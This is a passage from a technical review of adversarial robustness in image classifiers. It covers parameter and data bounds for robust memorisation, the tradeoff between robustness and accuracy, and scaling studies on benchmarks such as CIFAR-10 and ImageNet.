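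These results are consistent with the law of robustness, under which an ordinary fit takes about n parameters and a smooth one about n × d. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small change in a parameter changes the output only slightly, whereas in the lookup network changing one digit of a weight can flip a label. Their proof depends on the total number of bits in the parameters, which is about n for the lookup network. Substituting n for p in the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, or 32 when d is 1,000. The lookup network therefore can't be smooth, but plain memorisation doesn't require it to be. The lookup network also has to work for the worst possible arrangement of examples, while the law applies to random draws with noisy labels.

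### The bounds for a million examples

Kim and colleagues proved that for some datasets, a ReLU network that robustly memorises the data has at least about this many parameters:

$$p\;\gtrsim\;\rho^2\, d\,\min(n,d)\;+\;d\;+\;\sqrt{n}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\,\sqrt{d}\right)$$

They also proved that the following numbers are enough for every dataset, apart from logarithmic factors and about d further weights that connect the inputs to the network:

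- √n, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n × d^(1/4) × ρ^(1/2), if ρ is between that value and 1/(5√d)
- n × d² × ρ⁴, if ρ is larger

The table gives both bounds for n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Robustness ratio | Some datasets need at least | Every dataset can manage with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000006 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 100 million |
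| 0.5 | 250,000 | 60 billion |
| 0.9 | 810,000 | 660 billion |

In the first row, robustness needs no extra parameters, because plain memorisation also takes 2,000 once the input weights are included. But a ratio of 6 in a billion is too small to be useful in practice. If the closest cat and dog images are a distance of 2 apart, the attacker may move an image by only 6 billionths, far less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Above this ratio, nobody has proved that robustness needs no extra parameters, but it might need none up to a ratio of about 0.03, because the lower bound hardly rises until then.

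### Why the lower bound rises

The first term of the lower bound comes from the width of the first layer. The argument uses a dataset with one example at the origin and d others, each one unit along a different axis. The example at the origin has one label and the others have the opposite label. The smallest distance between the classes is 1, so the attack radius is ρ/2.

A first layer with m units reduces the d input values to m numbers. If m is less than d, an input can move in some directions without changing any of these numbers, and those directions form a subspace of d − m dimensions. If an attacker can shift the origin and one of the axis points until the difference between them lies in this subspace, the first layer maps both shifted points to the same m numbers. The network therefore gives them the same label and gets one of them wrong.

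The attacker can move each of the two points by up to ρ/2 and so change their difference by up to ρ. Every axis point must therefore lie at least ρ away from the subspace. But the squared distances from the d axis points to a subspace of d − m dimensions always add up to m. Their average is m/d, so at least one axis point lies within √(m/d) of the subspace. This means ρ is at most √(m/d), so m is at least ρ² × d. For a ratio of 0.5 and 1,000 dimensions, the first layer needs at least 250 units with 1,000 weights each, which gives the 250,000 in the table.

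Kim and colleagues have a stronger result for attacks that can change every pixel by a fixed amount. At any ratio above 0.5, the first layer may need as many units as there are input values.

The last term comes from the VC dimension. Kim and colleagues show that a network that can robustly memorise any two points can also label k other points in every possible way, where k is 1/(1 − ρ²) rounded down. When the ratio ρ is 0.9, k is 5.

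To see why, take the points one unit along each of the first k axes, and choose any combination of plus and minus labels for them. A training example whose first k coordinates are 1 or −1 to match these labels gets the label plus, and its mirror image gets the label minus. The two examples are 2√k apart, so the attack radius is ρ√k, which is at least √(k − 1). Each axis point with a plus label matches the first example in one of these k coordinates and differs by 1 in the other k − 1, so it is √(k − 1) away. That is within the attack radius, so the network must label it plus. Likewise, each axis point with a minus label is √(k − 1) from the mirror image, so the network must label it minus.

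The n training examples can form n/2 such pairs, so the network's VC dimension is at least about n/(1 − ρ²). The VC dimension is also at most about p², so p must be at least about the square root of n/(1 − ρ²). In the worked example this term is small, starting at 1,000 parameters and never exceeding about 32,000, even when the ratio is close to 1.

### How the upper bounds work

Kim and colleagues' networks first project the data onto fewer dimensions. Projecting from d dimensions to m shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about √(d/m), but an attacker can still move a projected point by the full attack radius. The balls around different examples stay apart only if ρ is at most about 0.4 × √(m/d). The network must therefore keep about ρ² × d dimensions, so the stronger the attack, the less it can reduce the dimension.

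If the attack is weak enough to allow a projection to about log n dimensions, the network divides the projected space into a grid, numbers the cells, and looks up each cell's label with the method of Vardi and colleagues. This works perfectly if the grid can be shifted so that no ball touches the edge of a cell. The more balls there are, the smaller they must be to guarantee that such a shift exists, so the attack strength below which robustness needs no extra parameters falls as n grows.

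For somewhat stronger attacks, the network processes the examples in groups and shifts the grid for each group. Some balls then cross the edge of a cell. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from one cell's number to the next, and it may give the wrong label in a thin band along the edge. Kim and colleagues can make these bands so thin that a random point in a ball almost never falls into one. But an attacker doesn't choose points at random, and could still make the network fail by finding a band. The 180,000 in the table is therefore a guarantee against attackers only if the developer adds units that can switch abruptly.

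Above a ratio ρ of about 1/√d, the network needs layers about ρ² × d units wide, each with about ρ⁴ × d² weights. The construction needs about n such layers for n examples, so a million examples would take about a million layers, which is impractical. The upper bounds show only that suitable parameter settings exist, and training might not find them.

### What the gap leaves open

At a ratio of 0.5, robust memorisation might take anywhere from 125 to 30 million times as many parameters as plain memorisation. Before Kim and colleagues' work, the best bounds at this ratio were even further apart, at about 2,000 and a trillion.

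The gap between the bounds also leaves it unclear how fast the number of parameters needed for robustness grows. Doubling the attack radius multiplies the main term of the lower bound by 4 and the upper bound by 16. Doubling the number of examples doubles the upper bound but barely changes the lower one, because the dataset that forces a wide first layer needs only 1,001 of the million examples. So these theorems don't establish whether robustness multiplies the required number of parameters by a larger factor as datasets grow.

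Two other constructions suggest that about n × d parameters, a billion in the example, may often be enough. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that this many suffice, up to logarithmic factors, at any ratio below 0.5 when the distance between the classes is fixed. At a ratio of 0.4, the bound of Kim and colleagues is 26 billion. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because Li and colleagues count only nonzero connections, while Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices.

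The other is the two-layer network that Shmalo built to show that a smooth fit is possible. It has about 2 × n × d parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 5, so if the labels are 1 and −1, its score can't change sign within 0.2 of a training example. Among a million random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the closest two are about 1.2 apart. On such data, the network is robust up to a ratio of about 0.3 with 2 billion parameters, instead of the 8 billion that Kim and colleagues' formula gives. Kim and colleagues' lower bound shows that some datasets need about n × d parameters at any fixed ratio if there are no more examples than dimensions. Nobody has proved this for cases like this one, with far more examples than dimensions.

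The lower bounds concern the hardest datasets. If a hyperplane separates two classes with a wide margin, a single unit with d + 1 parameters is robust, however many examples there are.

### New inputs can require exponentially many parameters

Robust memorisation doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist attack. Under attack, it classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of new images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly, so only its robustness failed to generalise. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2023) proved that adversarial training leads to this outcome for a network they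 analysed.

Li and colleagues argue that practical networks may be too small to be robust on new inputs. Their evidence is a dataset that is trivial to classify without an attack. Each point on a grid with ten positions along each of d − 1 axes gets one of two labels in an arbitrary pattern. The last coordinate encodes the label and is a tiny amount above 0.5 for one class and below 0.5 for the other.

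Without an attack, a classifier can read the label from whether the last coordinate is slightly above or below 0.5. Li and colleagues show that a linear classifier can learn to separate such data from a number of examples proportional to d. But an attacker who can change the last coordinate by more than its distance from 0.5 can remove this information. A robust classifier still exists, because points with different labels are at least one grid step apart, but it has to store the label of every grid position.

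There are 10^(d−1) positions, so the networks that do this for every possible pattern need an exponentially large VC dimension. The proof combines these networks into a single one with about p³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most about p⁶. The parameter count p must therefore be at least about the sixth root of the number of positions. That is 10 billion parameters in 61 dimensions and about 10^166 in 1,000 dimensions. With fewer parameters, at least about a tenth of inputs are open to attack for some pattern.

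In this example, the number of parameters needed jumps from d + 1 to an exponential number as soon as the attack radius exceeds the tiny amount in the last coordinate. The result holds for ReLU networks and for every other kind of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

Li and colleagues conjecture that this is why robust accuracy drops on new images, and that better training methods won't fix it. The theorem only weakly supports the conjecture, because the labels on the grid follow no pattern apart from the one coordinate that the attacker can erase, while cats and dogs differ in many ways that survive a small change to each pixel. Schmidt and colleagues objected to a different impossibility theorem because it would also apply to human vision, although people easily recognise most of the altered images that fool classifiers. The same objection applies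 here, since a human brain couldn't memorise 10^999 arbitrary labels. People's success with altered photographs therefore suggests that photographs aren't like the grid.

Real images also vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. If the data lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions, and the attacker's changes must keep them on it, Li and colleagues prove that the number of parameters needs to be exponential only in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. They cite a study that compressed the 784 pixels of each MNIST image to about ten numbers. But they prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

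For MNIST, neither bound is informative. If the two classes differ by at least 0.1 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the lower bound for k = 10 is about 2 parameters, ignoring constants. The upper bound is above 10^27 for an attack at half the largest possible radius, even without the logarithmic factor. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, about 200,000 parameters were enough for about 90% robust accuracy.

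### A link to the law of robustness

More and colleagues link the law of robustness to new inputs through the difference between a model's squared error under attack on new examples and on its training examples. They prove that this difference is at least

$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+Lr\right)^2$$

where σ² is the noise level, R is the training error without an attack, L is the Lipschitz constant and r is the attack radius. If the noise level is 0.36, the training error is 0.09, L is 1 and r is 0.1, the difference is at least 0.36 − 0.4² = 0.2. If r is 0.3, the formula gives zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any difference.

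The bound gets weaker as the attack gets stronger, and it reflects more the noise the model has memorised than anything the attacker does. It covers squared error, not the classification losses developers normally use. More and colleagues note that the bound would depend on the number of parameters only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

### Robustness can also require more data

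The CIFAR-10 network might have failed because it had too few training examples, rather than too few parameters. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. Each image consists of d values and is the average image of its class plus random noise. The average image of one class has values of about 1 or −1, and the average image of the other class is its negative. The noise has a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4) per value. For 1,000 values that limit is about 5.6, so the noise in any single value can be much larger than the class average.

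Even so, one labelled example is enough to classify new images with an error of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example itself as its weights, and the weak evidence from 1,000 values adds up. If an attacker can change every value by up to ε, one example is still enough when ε is very small, at most about 0.04 for 1,000 values. For larger ε, the number of examples required is about ε² × √d, where d is the number of values. Doubling ε therefore quadruples the number of examples required, and for a fixed ε, 100 times as many values require ten times as many examples.

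If the number of examples is smaller than this by a logarithmic factor, no classifier does much better than guessing. The attacker computes the best estimate of the average image that the training examples allow. When there are few examples, the values in this estimate are small. After one example they are typically about 0.18, while the true values are about 1. The attacker subtracts the estimate from images of one class and adds it to images of the other, so the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples.

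The argument applies to every model and every training method, so a developer can't make up for missing data with more parameters. Schmidt and colleagues measured the size of an attack by the largest change it makes to any one input value. Wu and colleagues note that Bhagoji and others later extended the result to other measures.

The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second setting, every value is 1 or −1, and each agrees with the average image slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and it can learn from a single example.

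MNIST resembles this second setting, since most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it came close to the best robust accuracy of the time even with ordinary training. The fixed layer also reduced the network's capacity, because the original network could have learned the same step. Design can therefore replace both data and parameters if the developer knows what kind of change the attacker will make.

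Colour photographs offer no such shortcut, and thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from SVHN, which has more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. They chose the best network size and training attack for each subset, so that a poor choice wouldn't distort the comparison. As the subsets grew, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

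## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Robust image classifiers nearly always have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. For some tasks this loss is unavoidable, however much data or capacity the developer has. For photographs and the usual attack radii, most of it seems to come from too little training data and imperfect training methods. On CIFAR-10, developers have recovered most of the loss without using a larger network.

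### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature of the input is reliable: it equals the label with a high probability p, such as 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the other features is weak, equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

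Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from η to −η. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so their average predicts the correct label only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

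A bound follows from the inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels. Without an attack, they conflict when the reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak ones. Under attack, they conflict when the reliable feature is right, so the classifier should follow that feature. These inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier must treat them alike.

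Let q be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the reliable feature. This causes a clean error of (1 − p) × q and allows a robust accuracy of p × q. If the clean error is at most δ, then q is at most δ/(1 − p), which gives

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The classifier could also classify some attacked inputs correctly by predicting the opposite of what all its features indicate, but this would lower its clean accuracy by more than it raised its robust accuracy.

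If p is 95% and the clean accuracy is 99%, the classifier can follow the reliable feature in at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of conflicts. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. This limit rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the reliable feature alone. In this task, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and more data or parameters can't reduce that loss.

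Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real networks. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 89.6% when the training attacks had a radius of 2, 86.5% at 4 and 79.6% at 8. These results fit the model, but the training method could also be the cause of the drop.

### Clean error and boundary error

A robust classifier must label an input correctly and keep its decision boundary at least the attack radius away from that input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts. Clean error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary. For example, RobustBench lists one of the paper's CIFAR-10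 networks with 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy. Its 46.9% robust error consists of 15.1 points of clean error and 31.8 points of boundary error.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's answers on the clean and the attacked input, whether or not the answers are correct. The weight β controls how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different weights:

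| Weight β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first increase in β raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. The second raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, robustness hardly reduces clean accuracy.

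The split holds for every classifier, including one with no error of either kind, so it doesn't prove that a tradeoff is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a real tradeoff. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes, each as wide as the attack radius, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. One that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. The example depends on the stripes touching, which lets an attacker always reach the other class.

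### How far apart are real classes?

Classes of photographs don't seem to touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared every training image with its nearest neighbour from another class. They measured distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the attack radius by half the smallest distance gives the robustness ratio:

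| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "fish". The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels that no classifier could get right. The ratios also depend on the chosen radius. MNIST's ratio is 0.81 at a radius of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used for that dataset.

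These ratios can't be used in Kim and colleagues' bounds for a million examples, because those bounds use Euclidean distance and the ratios use the largest difference in any one value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, but two images whose largest difference is 0.212 might be only 0.212 apart. Kim and colleagues' result for changes to every pixel can require a first layer as wide as the input when the ratio is above 0.5. Only SVHN exceeds 0.5 in the table, and it may be easier than the datasets in their proof.

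A perfectly robust classifier exists in principle at any ratio up to 1. Yang and colleagues construct one that measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by at most r, the image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. But building this classifier requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, and the construction doesn't show how large a network would have to be or how to train it.

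The distances are also weaker evidence than they look, because a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, any two inputs differ widely in at least one. Among 50,000 random inputs, the closest two with different labels would differ by about 4 in some feature, compared with an attack radius of 0.06, so the robustness ratio would be only about 0.03. A classifier could memorise this sample robustly even though no classifier could be both very accurate and robust on new inputs from the task.

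Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Tsipras and colleagues had answered this argument by noting that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

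People aren't perfectly robust either. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images using their best network, and in a small study, people judged that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. This suggests a ceiling of around 90% on robust accuracy at the usual radius, but it doesn't show that a classifier must give up clean accuracy to reach it.

### Too little data

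Raghunathan and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to the limited number of training examples. A model with more parameters than examples can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to produce a simple fit. Requiring the model to fit additional points can make the simplest fit worse on other inputs, even if every additional label is correct.

They illustrate this with a linear model of three features. The true output is the first feature plus the third, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). From the single example (0, 0, 1), the fit with the smallest weights is (0, 0, 1), in which only the first weight is wrong. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest fit to (½, ½, 1), which splits the first feature's weight equally between the first two features. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared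 error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error disappears.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more of the training images. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy on small training sets and reducing it on larger ones. These results can both be true, because a proof by Min and others, cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, shows that for weak attacks the gap can first grow with the amount of data and then shrink to zero. If the attack is strong enough to change an input's true label, the gap remains even with infinite data.

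The additional images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label many more, and then trains a robust network on all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues did this with 500,000 unlabelled photographs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
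| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Without the extra photographs, the robust network's clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower than the ordinary network's. With them, it was still 4.6 points lower, because the ordinary network improved too. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a 2026 paper, also found that more examples lowered both clean and robust error.

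The loss of accuracy also depends on the attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift CIFAR-10 images instead of changing their pixels, robust training raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Rotated photographs are plausible inputs, so training on them probably helps the network classify ordinary ones too.

### Better training methods

Reducing robust overfitting can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%, but some of the TRADES network's original loss in both kinds of accuracy was avoidable.

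Newer loss functions have had a similar effect. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a loss that improved on TRADES by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, using the same network and no extra data. The training method in *Robust Alignment* (2026) also improved both accuracies compared with standard adversarial training.

A network's capacity can also affect whether robust training lowers its accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with a heavily weighted TRADES loss. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training, while the larger network lost none.

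### The best current models

The strongest robust networks are still less accurate than the best ordinary ones on the standard benchmarks. The CIFAR figures for robust networks come from RobustBench, and the other figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

| Benchmark | Attack radius | Clean accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best ordinary network |
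|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs than the robust ones. When Bunzel compared only networks of the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include models from as early as 2018 and 2019. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, a 2022 paper, compared ordinary and robust training on three ImageNet networks and found a loss of about 10 points.

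A developer can regain some clean accuracy by using more compute on each prediction. Two RobustBench entries that combine an ordinary network with a robust one reach about 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%.

The newest robust model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported robust accuracies of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 for a network that makes random choices while computing its answer. The paper used a version of the standard attack suite that averages over 20 random draws, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Unusual defences also tend to score lower when researchers design attacks for them. One RobustBench entry fell from 71.3% to 64.2% under such an attack.

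### How much of the loss is inherent?

Comparing networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, separates the effects of data and training method from those of capacity. In an experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training lowered this network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. A later WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, trained with 10 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Its robust accuracy is also higher, at 63.9% compared with 45.8%, even though RobustBench tests it with stronger attacks.

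The remaining loss is 1.1 points relative to RobustBench's ordinary network of the same design, or 2.7 points relative to the one that Raghunathan and colleagues trained with extra photographs. So at least about two thirds of the original 7.9-point loss was not inherent in the task or caused by the network's size. Adding photographs alone recovered 4.5 points. The next 1.9 points came from more images and a different training method together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

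The inherent loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is thus probably at most a few points at this level of robustness. It could be larger for a network with robust accuracy near 90%, which nobody has built. It would certainly be larger for attacks strong enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

The inherent loss is harder to estimate for ImageNet. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data, so developers have barely tried the approach that worked best on CIFAR-10.

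## How far has scale made image classifiers robust?

Image classifiers have slowly become more robust as developers trained larger networks on more images. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 44% for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, and 71% for the best result six years later. The best result has since reached about 75%. Larger networks helped mainly when developers also had more and better images to train them on.

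### 238 training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues made the most detailed study of how robustness grows with scale. They trained WideResNets, a common image classifier design, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make more, and trained each network on between 5 million and 100 million of them. They trained all the networks with the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack. The 238 runs took more than 10^22 arithmetic operations.

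The synthetic images came in seven levels of quality, mostly because some generators ran for fewer steps than others. The researchers measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. A perfect match would score 0, and the image sets scored between 1.65 and 35.5. With rare exceptions, a network trained on each image only once, so the results show how much a new image helps.

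### The fitted formula

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted several formulas to these runs. In the main one, the loss on attacked test images depends on the number of parameters p, the number of training images n and the FID of those images, F:

$$\text{loss}\;=\;\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}\;+\;\frac{9.89}{(1+F)^{0.28}\,n^{0.23}}\;+\;0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too few images. Doubling p reduces the first by 15%, and doubling n does the same to the second. The second term is smaller for poor images, because adding more of them helps less. The third term does not depend on the size of the network or the dataset, and only better images can lower it.

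The linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss gives the robust accuracy. With perfect images and unlimited parameters and data, the loss is 0.48 and the robust accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the plateau is about 84%.

Their most robust network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. The formula gives it a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Its actual score was 73.71% under AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The match is partly luck, since the network also trained on some real images and AutoAttack is slightly stronger than the attack behind the formula. The formula also shows where the missing 26.3 points went:

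| Cause | Robust accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Too few parameters | 4.4 |
| Too few images | 5.6 |
| Imperfect images | 6.1 |
| Remainder that scale can't remove | 10.2 |

A network ten times as large would gain 1.9 points, and ten times as many images would add 2.3.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between network size and number of images. With good images, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the network about 3.0 times as large and use 3.3 times as many images. With the poorest images, a separate fit gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for its budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute for a network with 79 million parameters and reached 71.6%.

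Even with unlimited perfect images, they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is about 700 million times the roughly 1.4 × 10^21 operations their best network took. The formula implies a network with trillions of parameters, trained on tens of trillions of images 32 pixels wide.

### What people see in the attacked images

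AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

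Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created a clear picture of the wrong class, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The others no longer showed anything recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and people's is 96.5%.

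A network with 90% robust accuracy would match people, so the remaining ten points may be mostly a flaw in the test. If an attack changes an image of a horse into a convincing dog, the test still counts "dog" as an error, and adding parameters can't fix that.

This is consistent with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, because an attacker can aim for any image that looks like a dog, not only the dog photographs in the dataset.

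The human study is small, and its participants were the researchers themselves. They also misclassified some of the clean versions of the attacked images. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, which suggests that the attack caused only about 6 of the 9.5 points of human error. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might have caused more human errors.

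The plateau is also uncertain. A second formula, with a more complicated term for image quality, gives about 87%. For a budget of 10^25 operations and good images, the fits imply a robust accuracy of 79%, 80% or 88%, with the highest figure coming from a simple power law that has no plateau.

### More compute without more images

Debenedetti and colleagues were more pessimistic about compute. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 million to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. Among the most robust networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute raises a robust accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take millions of times as much.

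Yet other developers had already passed 70% with the same design and only about five times as much training, because they had 50 million synthetic images from a better generator. The curve is nearly flat because Debenedetti and colleagues increased compute without increasing the supply of images beyond a million. They acknowledge this, and report that networks trained with synthetic images improved much faster with compute. Network size also mattered more when those images were used.

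Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, collected published results that make it possible to compare size with data:

| Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy, 36 million parameters | Robust accuracy, 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| 100 million, older generator | 63.4% | 66.1% |
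| 20 million (small network) or 50 million (large), newer generator | 67.3% | 70.7% |

In the first two rows, making the network seven times as large adds between 2 and 3 points. The last row is 6 or 7 points higher than the first with no extra parameters, although the training methods also differ somewhat. The small network trained on the newest images is more robust than the large one trained on the older images.

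Published results can be hard to repeat. Debenedetti and colleagues followed one published recipe as closely as they could and got 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them using self-attention. Their smaller network, with 85 million parameters, reached 71.3%, slightly more than the WideResNet with 267 million. Making the transformer 3.6 times as large raised this to 72.2%, while training the smaller one three times as long, for a similar amount of compute, raised it to 72.5%. The larger network reached 75.0% when trained five times as long.

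For a WideResNet of the same size trained for as long, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about 73%, even if every image is new. The transformer saw the same 50 million generated images about ten times each, along with some real ones. A better design can therefore exceed the formula's prediction, and perhaps also its plateau.

### A billion parameters and a billion images

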